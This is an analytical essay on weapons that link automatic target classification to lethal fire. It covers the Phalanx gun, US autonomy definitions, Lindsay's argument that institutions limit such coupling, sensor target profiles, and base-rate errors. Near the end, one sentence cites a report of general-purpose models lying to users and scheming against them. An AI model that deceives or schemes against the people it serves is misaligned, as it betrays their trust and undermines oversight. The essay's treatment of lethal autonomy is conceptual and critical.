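# Automatic target classification linked to automatic lethal action: current practice and what limits it

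## What it means to link target classification to automatic fire

A classifier is software or hardware that assigns a label, such as "missile" or "truck", to what a sensor detects. In many weapons, the label is only information for a crew, who then decide what to do. Other weapons use coupling, meaning that the label triggers an engagement (the use of a weapon against a particular target) with no separate human decision on that target.

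Navies have had guns that classify targets and fire on them automatically since about 1980, long before the current wave of machine learning, though current debates are more often about drones. The extent to which armed forces let classification trigger fire varies widely between weapons, and sometimes from day to day for the same weapon. The political scientist Jon R. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that the institutions around a weapon account for much of that variation.

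### One engagement from start to finish

The think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions ending in an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call this a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a kill chain. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on American and many allied warships, performs every step in one machine. It is meant to stop anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences, according to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021).

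Suppose a missile is approaching a ship, and a sailor has already switched the ship's gun to automatic mode. During detection, a search radar sweeps the area around the ship and measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and height of each object it picks up. The system has not yet classified any of these objects.

The gun's computer then classifies each object, by public accounts using a short set of tests. It checks whether the object is getting closer, whether an object not heading straight for the ship could still turn and hit it, and whether the object's speed falls within set limits. An object that passes is labelled a threat. None of these tests involves recognising an image, and the gun reportedly makes no use of identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. The classifier therefore picks out objects that move like an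 incoming missile, which is a narrower test than a sailor would apply. The system treats these objects as attacks because people judged beforehand that anything behaving that way near the ship was probably hostile. The current version of the gun also has an electro-optical sensor for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. That judgement is less reliable for these targets, because harmless traffic can look much like the threat.

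The mount then swings towards the object, and a second antenna with a narrower, more precise view takes over tracking. The computer follows the object until the chance of a hit is highest.

The mode setting then determines whether the gun fires automatically or the computer displays a recommendation to fire and a sailor decides. Detection, classification and tracking run the same way in both modes, so only this step links classification to automatic fire, and the crew can add or remove that link by changing the mode.

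While the gun fires, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, the radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the computer corrects the aim. The last step is kill assessment, which is also a classification: the machine must label the object as destroyed or still a threat before it ceases fire or continues. An older sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists nine such functions, from search to cease fire, and notes that separate systems usually performed them. The Phalanx was new because it combined them all in one mount and didn't require a person to act between them.

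In a supervised mode, the Phalanx fires on its own unless a sailor watching at the console stops it. Air defence systems commonly offer a choice of modes. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) distinguishes a manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch, from an automatic mode, in which the system senses targets and fires on them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

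The best-known official definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" from the older wording, "a human operator", which some publications still quote. The change matters little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

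This definition depends on what the human does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A radar and a few rules about speed and heading can qualify, but a drone with an advanced neural network may not if someone has to approve each strike.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends largely on the word "select". An operator has selected a target only by choosing an individual object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count. The sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic has approved only a class, roughly "fast objects closing on this ship". No one has chosen the individual missile, which may not have been launched yet. The machine makes that selection, so the gun is an autonomous weapon, and has been since the navy first installed it, aboard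 the carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. Giving an operator a stop button does not change this, because the department expressly counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous.

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. British doctrine, since withdrawn, described the Phalanx as "automated", as the scholar Tom Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with supervised ones, a narrower definition than the one in the directive's own glossary, and describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, uses a broader definition, under which an autonomous weapon detects a target and applies force to it on the basis of sensor inputs. It counts the Phalanx and its Dutch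 counterpart, the Goalkeeper, as early examples. Much of the dispute over whether autonomous weapons "exist yet" is about these definitions. The narrower term "coupling" avoids some of it, because a Phalanx in automatic mode has a coupling whether the gun is called automated or autonomous.

The department also excluded mines from the directive, although a mine detonates on a sensor reading without anyone deciding to fire. The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the definition should extend to software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because such software can "select and engage" in the directive's sense even though it never leaves the command post. If that is right, a search for coupling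 has to cover the network as well as the munition, because the classifier and the warhead may be in different places.

### Four ways to divide the work

People in this field often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms merge two arrangements that work quite differently, so the table separates them.

| Arrangement | Shorthand | US category | Coupling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks the target and software steers | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No |
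| Software proposes a target and a person approves | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Software fires with nobody watching | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes |

In earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on its target and explodes), software did only the steering. An operator flew the weapon for most of its flight and gave up control at the final dive, when the guidance system could pursue the selected target even without a radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. This is last-stage guidance, in which software steers a drone through its final approach to a target a person has already chosen. The software can still lose the target or drift onto something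 else, but it does not search for one.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch fit the semi-autonomous category less clearly, because the seeker switches on in flight and homes in on what it finds. The U.S. Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people use the missile, since the same missile fired carelessly into a crowded area would be selecting its own targets.

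In some systems, software finds and proposes a target and a person approves the attack. The Patriot, a US Army air defence missile system, works this way in its semi-automatic mode, which CNAS (2017) describes as "very much an operator-in-the-loop system". The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, reportedly does too. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on whether to engage. The US categories group this arrangement with last-stage guidance, which hides a difference in what the operator knows. An operator who finds a target before launching at it knows why it is a target, whereas one who approves a proposal may know little beyond what is on the screen.

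In their automatic modes, the Patriot and the Phalanx fire unless someone stops them. CNAS treats the Patriot's switch to this mode as a jump in capability rather than a small step up in computer support, even though the launcher and missiles are the same. The Altius could also come to operate this way. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which suggests that it doesn't need approval for each strike, though its users have so far insisted on approving each one.

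Firm examples of weapons that fire with nobody watching are harder to find. Just Security says the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks radar transmitters, is "arguably" one. A newer candidate is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. It is unclear how far to believe this. CSIS ranks the V2U closest to full autonomy and says no one has yet fielded a fully autonomous weapon, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. There was a similar dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Outsiders can learn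 from wreckage or a brochure what a drone was capable of, but not which mode its users had chosen.

### Why coupling is a matter of degree

For any single shot, either a person decided on that target or nobody did. A weapon in service is much harder to describe with a yes or no, because two weapons can both link classification to automatic fire yet differ greatly in how much their users have delegated to them.

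"Incoming missile" is a narrow class of target with few innocent members. "Armoured vehicle" is wider, and "hostile soldier" is wider still and far harder to identify from sensor data. American policy has long reflected these differences. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 policy allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text refers instead to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and exempts such defensive uses from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

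The area a weapon covers determines what else its classifier might encounter. A ship's gun covers a small circle around the ship, and the crew can usually see or hear about most of what enters it. A drone that searches a whole district will encounter objects that nobody considered before launch. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, the older sensor-triggered weapons were mostly defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to set target profiles. Those limits probably explain much of why these weapons caused so little controversy for so long.

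According to PAX, there is a period after deployment in which the weapon can apply force without direct human approval. That period might be the few minutes of an attack or the many hours of a patrol, and the longer it lasts, the more outdated the original decision becomes. Just Security gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person selected a specific group at launch, but it is doubtful that the group still exists, and the weapon may have gone from semi-autonomous to autonomous without anyone touching a control. The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a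 time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further input. It remains unclear how tightly a commander must define the group before launch.

The time left for a veto may matter most, and the formal categories do not capture it. If operators have no time to use their veto, a supervised weapon is very close to an unsupervised one. The Phalanx opens fire at roughly two kilometres, a distance that a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in a little over six seconds. In that time the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act. Watts adds that the gun can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Under the US definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a sensible test, but whether a weapon passes depends on the speed of the attack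 and the state of the crew as much as on the design.

Officers, lawyers, engineers and ministries, not the classifier, set these limits, and they do so through institutions. An institution is a set of rules people make to coordinate their actions, together with the organisations and shared practices that keep the rules working. In this field, institutions include rules of engagement (a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force), data standards, training schools, test ranges and treaties.

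Lindsay writes that coupling classifiers to lethal decisions "is already happening, to some extent". He adds that how far it goes in a given case "depends on the suitability of complementary institutions", meaning institutions that supply an automated system with reliable data and settled judgments about when to act.

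## Lindsay's argument that institutions set the limit

Lindsay's argument starts from the economic idea that when one ingredient of a decision gets cheaper, the others become more valuable. He worked this out with the economist Avi Goldfarb before applying it to military institutions on his own. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, which includes recognising an object in a picture as well as forecasting, so every classifier makes predictions. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. In Lindsay's example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

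The judgment behind the Phalanx gun is easy to miss because people made it long before any missile arrived, when they decided they would rather risk shooting at something harmless than lose a ship.

### Cheap prediction and costly judgment

Machine learning has made prediction much easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to a fall in the price of bread, which leads people to buy more butter. An armed force that can classify more objects faster likewise has a greater need for good data and for people who can decide which labels are worth acting on.

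Classification can be coupled to automatic action when people can state in advance exactly which conditions call for which action. One decision then covers any number of later cases, and a machine can carry it out. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to move decisions towards the top of an organisation. Where cases differ too much to be decided in advance, somebody has to judge each one, and decisions spread down to junior staff. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses point to a single treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

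Goldfarb had already helped to build a formal model of this in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff in every state of the world, and a risky one, whose payoff may be higher or lower depending on the state. Standard decision theory assumes that the person knows the payoff of each action in each state. In this model the person doesn't know and has to work it out. This work is judgment, and the time it takes counts as a loss.

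Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe action yields 0 and the risky one yields either +10 or −30, with equal odds in each of two possible states. The risky action averages −10, so a sensible person chooses the safe one. A perfect forecast of which state will occur doesn't help on its own, because the risky action still averages −10 in either state. But if the person also works out what the risky action yields in the forecast state, they can take it when it yields 10 and decline it when it would lose 30. Their average rises to 5, minus the loss from the delay. The forecast helps by sparing them the effort of working out the risky action's result in the other state.

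Better prediction and better judgment make each other more valuable when judgment is neither very slow nor very quick. If judgment is very slow, people don't use it, and the forecast stays worthless. If it is very quick, people can think through both states beforehand, and further improvements in judgment make the forecast less useful.

In the model, the safe action roughly corresponds to holding fire and the risky one to firing. But a ship's crew with a missile six seconds away has no safe action and no time to work out payoffs, so the judgment has to be made beforehand. The model also has a single decision maker and no opponent. Agrawal and colleagues leave other agents to later research, which is a big omission when the model is applied to war.

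One of their suggestions counts against Lindsay's argument. They imagine ranking situations from common to rare. In common situations, people have learned what works and can program it. In the rarest, nobody can predict much, so the best option is a default rule, which a machine can follow as well as a person can. People still decide the cases in between. On this view, very complex tasks may be easier to automate than moderately complex ones. For a weapon, the default might be "hold fire", which few people would mind automating. It might also be "fire at whatever trips the sensor", which is how a mine works. A shortage of judgment therefore doesn't rule out coupling, since armed forces can always use a crude default rule.

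### Which military tasks suit automation

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is, with an example for each combination.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

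Logistics and administration suit machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already supplied the records and goals. Intelligence and planning also have plenty of data, but the data are hard to interpret and may stop being relevant when the mission changes, so people have to direct the software and check its output. In strategy and command, there are few good data and much disagreement about aims, which leaves little for a machine to do.

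Their table gives targeting error as an example of automation risk. The goal is clear enough to program, so the machine can act on it, but the data are too limited to tell targets reliably from everything else. An autonomous weapon might then mistake noncombatants or friendly forces for targets and fire on them.

That seems too pessimistic for some weapons. A ship's gun defending against missiles in open water has a defined goal and fairly good data, so by Goldfarb and Lindsay's own criteria it belongs with logistics. The same gun moves towards automation risk in a crowded strait, where airliners and fishing boats also appear on radar. The table is therefore most useful for classifying a weapon together with its setting.

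### Why war undermines data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war, or at least scarcer than in business. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay traces the shortage to institutions. Usable data depend on shared standards, access agreements and maintenance, and judgment depends on organisations that can hear different opinions, settle disputes and pass on values. Commercial AI developed in economies that provide these conditions, largely through law and international cooperation.

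States at war have no authority above them and strong reasons to deceive each other. Lindsay adds an argument from the theory of war. If both sides knew the true balance of power and interests, they would normally make a deal instead of fighting, so when a war breaks out, at least one side has probably misread the situation. These conditions make prediction difficult. War also makes judgment difficult, because allies, military services and political factions disagree about aims and about which targets are legitimate. The enemy deliberately worsens both problems by corrupting data or by moving the fight to places and targets that nobody prepared the software for.

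Lindsay expects automation to succeed where a task is routine and well regulated, so his argument doesn't rule out coupling in every case. He points out that wars contain a good deal of order. Geography limits what combatants can do, doctrine breaks operations into standard steps, and even in the world wars enemies observed some common restraints.

For a more detailed test, Lindsay borrows eight conditions from *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), in which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell use them to identify work that suits machine learning. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2018) links the conditions to methods that learn from very large sets of carefully labelled examples. Lindsay applies the conditions to war as follows.

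| Condition for machine learning | Lindsay's view of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Rare, because hundreds of factors interact |
| Large digital data sets exist or people can create them | Ranges and exercises help with some tactical tasks, but real combat brings surprises |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are vague, disputed and changing |
| The task needs no long reasoning or common sense | Most command decisions need broad knowledge and common sense |
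| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may investigate |
| Users can tolerate errors | Often true, though less so in nuclear operations or hostage rescues |
| The pattern to learn changes slowly | Opponents keep adapting |
| The task needs no dexterity or mobility | Fighting is physical, and equipment keeps breaking down |

Lindsay concludes that wartime conditions rarely satisfy Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list. Much of this argument concerns war as a whole, but they meant the list for individual tasks. Anti-missile fire from a ship satisfies it much better. The inputs are a few radar measurements, the goal is to stop the missile, and the crew learns within seconds whether it worked. The laws of flight also limit how quickly an attacker can change what a missile looks like on radar. The condition about data sets hardly applies, since the Phalanx's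 fixed tests don't need thousands of labelled examples.

Lindsay would probably accept this. He asks for analysis task by task and doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues similarly object that critics usually target "AI" in general, when the term covers many systems with different uses and limits.

A force can meet the condition about tolerating errors by having an excellent classifier or by not caring much whom it hits. It may also have settled on a terrible rule. In an essay that Georgia Tech (2026) republished after the American strikes on Iran, Lindsay discusses civilian deaths in Gaza that critics have blamed on Lavender, an Israeli system that supports decisions about targets. He thinks lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than people's tendency to trust computers too much. If so, permissive rules also complement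 automation, and they are easy to program. In his 2023 article, he similarly argues that a police state with wide surveillance and agreed aims is a promising place for AI. Institutions that are "suitable" for automation in his sense may be neither humane nor lawful.

### Parnas and the missile shield

Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a computer-run defence against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft, sat on an advisory panel for its computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

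The first difficulty Parnas raised was that the programmers would have to make assumptions about the targets. The software had to track warheads and tell them from decoys, but the attacker could change the characteristics of both on the day of the attack. The attacker might also disable sensors and communication links, so nobody could know beforehand which parts of the system would be available.

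Testing was another obstacle. Parnas described programming as a trial-and-error craft in which people rely on tests and users' complaints to find their mistakes, but nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test. He recalled that the military flew programmers to navy ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear missile war would last perhaps 30 to 90 minutes, which was too short for anyone to fix the software during the battle.

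He thought mathematical proof could not solve the problem. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, though researchers have since verified much larger ones. His deeper objection, which has held up better, was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for this system. The physicist Lin (1985) also warned in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for the job might be impossible.

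Parnas's scathing criticism of AI was aimed at programs built from rules of thumb that engineers collected from human experts. He asked whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. That objection barely applies to a modern classifier, which can learn patterns that no expert could put into words. His points about testing and repair apply much better, because a learned classifier also needs realistic trials and somebody to correct it.

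They also help explain why smaller defences fared better. A navy can fire at practice targets, study what went wrong and update the software before the next deployment. Parnas held that good software depends on experience with similar systems. Navies have that experience from decades of gun trials, but the builders of a shield meant for a single enormous battle could never get it.

Lindsay argues that Parnas's pessimism rests on political conditions as much as on engineering. This is Lindsay's reinterpretation, since Parnas insisted that his conclusions were not political. It is fair for the moving targets, where the difficulty comes from an enemy with reasons to surprise you. It also fits Parnas's complaint that people told him the software couldn't be built but wanted the funding to continue for the sake of research. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* describes a current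 version of that problem, in which industry leaders gain influence over the testing and oversight of technologies they have a financial stake in.

### Three things "how far" could mean

Lindsay's claim about the extent of automation could refer to what engineers can build, what works reliably, or what commanders and governments allow, and he moves between these meanings. He writes that fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible", which is mostly about what engineers can build. Elsewhere he says that institutions explain the potential for *successful* automation, which is about reliability. When he notes that coupling is already happening, he is describing what armed forces permit.

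If Lindsay means that a coupled weapon cannot be built where data are poor and judgments unsettled, mines are a counterexample. A contact mine needs no labelled data to explode, and Lindsay begins his history of autonomous weapons in the Georgia Tech essay with nineteenth-century naval mines. His claim might still hold for something as complicated as a robot army, but it fails as a general limit on coupling.

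The claim about reliability is more promising. It implies that the same weapon will make more mistakes when its users move it from a setting with good data and clear rules to one without them, and that better procedures should reduce mistakes even if the hardware stays the same. Evidence against Lindsay would include a weapon that worked just as well with bad data and confused orders, or a set of cases in which errors fell whenever sensors improved but barely changed when institutions improved.

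If the claim is about permission, we would expect commanders to allow automatic fire more often where data and rules are in good order, and to withdraw permission when they deteriorate. Counterexamples could include an army that hands more decisions to its classifiers while its data remains very poor, or a government with excellent data and clear rules that still requires a person to approve every strike.

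Lindsay's complements are data and judgment, so a fair test of the claim has to use only those. If the government's refusal in the second case also counted as an institution, no case could count against the claim.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence studies centre DKI APCSS, also supports treating permission as a choice. It argues that gaps in accountability come from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and are not built into the technology. But it warns that leaders may use a machine's output as moral cover, which gives them a motive to automate even when they have not done the judging. This is roughly the opposite of what the permission claim predicts.

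### Can the claim be wrong?

One concern is that people might judge institutions "suitable" only after seeing whether a weapon worked or shot down an airliner. In that case, the institutions' suitability couldn't explain the outcome.

Lindsay's earlier book suggests a way to avoid this. A *Book Review* of *Information Technology and Military Power* explains that he sorts cases by whether the external problem is constrained or unconstrained, and by whether the organisation's response is "organic" or "institutionalized". He expects the best results when an organisation has a well-structured response to a well-defined problem, and gives the Royal Air Force early in the Second World War as his example. An observer can assess both factors without knowing who won.

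The same approach could work for coupling. Before looking at a weapon's accident record, you could forecast it by asking who checks the weapon's data, how quickly corrections reach the crews, whether friendly aircraft can identify themselves, and whether written orders cover the situations the weapon is likely to meet.

So the claim need not be circular, but Lindsay gives no scale for measuring institutions and no way to weigh the eight conditions when they conflict, and anyone testing the claim has to settle both first. He is right that even the world wars had cooperative features, but this means that a determined defender of the claim could find some institution behind almost any success.

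### Jamming and speed as rival explanations

A simpler theory is that armed forces link classifiers to weapons when they have no alternative. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, its users must either let it find a target itself or lose the use of it. If a missile is seconds away, waiting for a person's approval may mean having no defence. Planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative justified automation in the same way. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, describes current targeting decisions that must be authorised within seconds.

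Lindsay now concedes part of this, writing in the Georgia Tech essay that some drones in the Russia-Ukraine war rely on AI to acquire targets because jamming rules out remote control. He doesn't mention institutions at that point, and they don't seem to help explain why anyone *wanted* the software.

Institutions may still explain whether automatic fire works. Jamming gives armies more reason to use a poor classifier, but it doesn't improve the classifier. The two theories are therefore compatible on reliability, and Lindsay's largely survives this objection. They conflict over what leads armies to permit automatic fire. If armies extend it whenever the pressure is high enough, whatever the state of their data and rules, institutions explain much less of the variation than he suggests.

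Slow regulation is weaker evidence against Lindsay's argument than it seems, because regulation is only one kind of institution. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that a growing number of deployed weapon systems already include AI, and that deployment has outpaced the rules. But an army might share battlefield data efficiently, as Ukraine has tried to do, even if its legislature has not yet passed a law on autonomous weapons.

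The best evidence would come from comparing two forces that face similar jamming but have different data and rules. If both link classification to lethal action to the same extent, jamming is probably the cause. Studying a single force over time would also help, especially if jamming grew quickly while its procedures stayed the same. Even then the result could be hard to interpret, because jamming can lead a force to create new institutions. An army whose drones keep losing contact has a strong reason to start collecting and labelling video. In that case jamming would be the original cause and institutions the means, so both would be part of the explanation.

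### Has better AI overtaken the argument?

Lindsay published his article in 2023, and parts of it have dated, such as his joke that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. By March 2026 he was citing a *Washington Post* report that American forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, thanks in part to AI. They used Anthropic's Claude within Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Lindsay classes this as decision support, since people chose the targets, so it is not a case of classification coupled to automatic lethal action.

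*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay's spring 2022 summary of their argument in The National Interest, looked at the first weeks of fighting in Ukraine. They saw AI being used in intelligence, logistics and cyber defence, and suggested that its indirect roles might matter more than its use on the battlefield. This forecast has proved about half right. Decision support has become central to modern armies, but drones that acquire their own targets appeared in the same war, and the summary gave such weapons little attention.

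Some of the eight conditions also matter less now. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell offered them in 2017 as a guide to the "current generation" of machine learning, when systems were far narrower than today's. General-purpose models can now follow long chains of reasoning, use a great deal of background knowledge and produce explanations on request, though an explanation may not match what caused the output. Models with broad prior training can also learn a new task from fewer examples, so sparse data is a smaller obstacle than it was when Goldfarb and Lindsay drew up their table.

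Even with better models, however, there is still an enemy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stresses that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside their training conditions. It is responding to proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground combat and cities, where unfamiliar conditions are normal. CNAS (2026) adds that general-purpose models bring new kinds of failure and are open to hacking and manipulation. The conditions about changing patterns and disputed goals look as strong as ever. Both my reading of the balance and Lindsay's claim would be wrong if newer models began to work reliably where feedback is poor and rules are muddled.

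Several critics instead dispute the argument's assumption that judgment stays with people. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". A CSIS commentary forecasts that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises work by Elise Annett and James Giordano, who treat AI systems as "epistemic actors" because the systems determine which data count as valuable. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) argues that corporate software is automating combat judgment while leaving just enough formal human control to deflect responsibility.

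Lindsay's answer in 2026 is that AI systems have no preferences, values or commitments about what happens in the world. That is harder to defend now that CNAS reports general-purpose models lying to their users and scheming against them. The model that Goldfarb helped to build offers him a better reply. Agrawal and colleagues accept that people can encode judgment in a machine, and a Phalanx in automatic mode already contains some, but that judgment still came from people. If a company's engineers decide which errors its classifier should avoid most, they have made part of the decision about when to fire, perhaps without any officer noticing. Lindsay's claim can accommodate this only if it counts the supplier among the institutions.

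## From sensor reading to the decision to fire

A classifier labels an object by comparing a sensor's measurements with a stored pattern, often scoring the match. In a weapon that couples classification to firing, a rule then determines from the label whether the weapon fires. Whoever writes that rule decides how much risk of error to accept.

In an invented example, a weapon monitors a road for enemy armoured vehicles. Its classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles, such as lorries and buses. Those rates would justify automatic fire on some roads, but if only about 1 in 100 passing vehicles were an enemy armoured vehicle, about half of the weapon's shots would be aimed at the wrong vehicle.

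### What each kind of sensor measures

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, calls the stored pattern a "target profile". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals among the things that can trigger a strike. A profile describes a type of object in those terms, so it leaves out whatever the sensor can't measure.

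The simplest target profiles, such as the one the Phalanx uses, describe how an object moves. They work at night, and engineers can write down the whole rule and see afterwards why an object met it. But movement doesn't reliably show what an object is or what it is there to do, since a friendly jet returning to base can move much like an attacker.

Other classifiers detect radio emissions, usually radar pulses, and compare their frequency and timing with a library of known transmitters. These labels can be quite specific, because different radar models transmit differently and few civilians operate air defence radars. But the label describes only the transmitter, not the people near it, and it may not show which side owns the radar if both have the same model.

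Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a large mass of steel causes in the earth's magnetic field, and acoustic sensors detect the noise of engines and propellers. Which ships the weapon classifies as targets depends on how detailed its target profile is. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon whose profile combines the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine. A sensor that reacts to any large steel hull can't distinguish a warship from a ferry.

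Visible-light and thermal camera images contain far more detail. A neural network trained on labelled pictures can tell a tank from a lorry, and often one model of tank from another. But nobody wrote down the pattern it uses, so nobody can inspect it the way they can inspect a speed limit. An image also shows only the outside of an object, from one angle, in whatever light there is. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture from radar echoes, works through cloud and darkness, but a vehicle's appearance in these pictures changes a lot with the viewing angle.

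Recognition involves two steps, and either can fail. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on synthetic aperture radar images, separates detection, which finds places in a large image where a target might be, from classification, which decides what is there. If detection misses a vehicle, the system cannot classify it.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that drones with last-stage guidance software had trouble following moving targets. Developers have had a year and a half since then to make improvements. These failures happened after a person had chosen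 the target, so they usually just wasted a drone, but the same errors matter more in a weapon that chooses its own targets.

### What a label leaves out about people

The laws of war protect people according to what they are doing and why, but sensors measure only physical properties. Surrender is the clearest example. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender, and governments disagree even about the white flag, which some read as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may produce sensor data similar to that of a soldier about to shoulder a rifle and fire.

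Injury has no standard appearance either. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's line to get medical care. The law protects all of them from attack, and a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds.

Whether soldiers may attack a civilian can depend on the civilian's intentions, which cameras don't record. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If the thief takes them to help the enemy, that counts as taking part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack the thief during that time. Someone stealing for personal gain keeps civilian protection from attack, even though the theft could look identical on video.

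The same difficulty affects objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops, then returns to ordinary service before the strike. Suppose a classifier recognised buses perfectly, and one in ten buses in the area was carrying soldiers. Nine out of ten shots at buses would then be unlawful, though every label was correct. A better camera wouldn't help, because the error comes from treating "bus" as "bus in military use". This is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, and to ban target profiles that represent people.

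Human soldiers get these decisions wrong too. The ICRC accepts that they are already complex for people, and it argues from legal reasoning and examples, without measured error rates for either people or machines. Software that recognised raised hands most of the time might do better than a frightened sentry in the dark. Context is a harder problem, because the meaning of a gesture can depend on what somebody shouted a minute earlier, or on whether the rest of the unit has already surrendered, and a classifier can't use information that never reached its sensor.

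The task is easier for the weapon on the road, because armoured vehicles are military by nature. But if a crew climbs out of a damaged vehicle to surrender, the label "armoured vehicle" is still correct, and it does not account for the crew.

### Error rates and base rates

How far to trust a classifier's flag depends on both the classifier and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the classifier examines. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass along each of two roads. One road is close to the front and closed to civilians, and half of its vehicles are targets. The other is open to everyone, and 1% of its vehicles are targets.

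| | Closed road | Open road |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Targets flagged (95%) | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other vehicles flagged (1%) | 50 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is a target | 99% | 49% |
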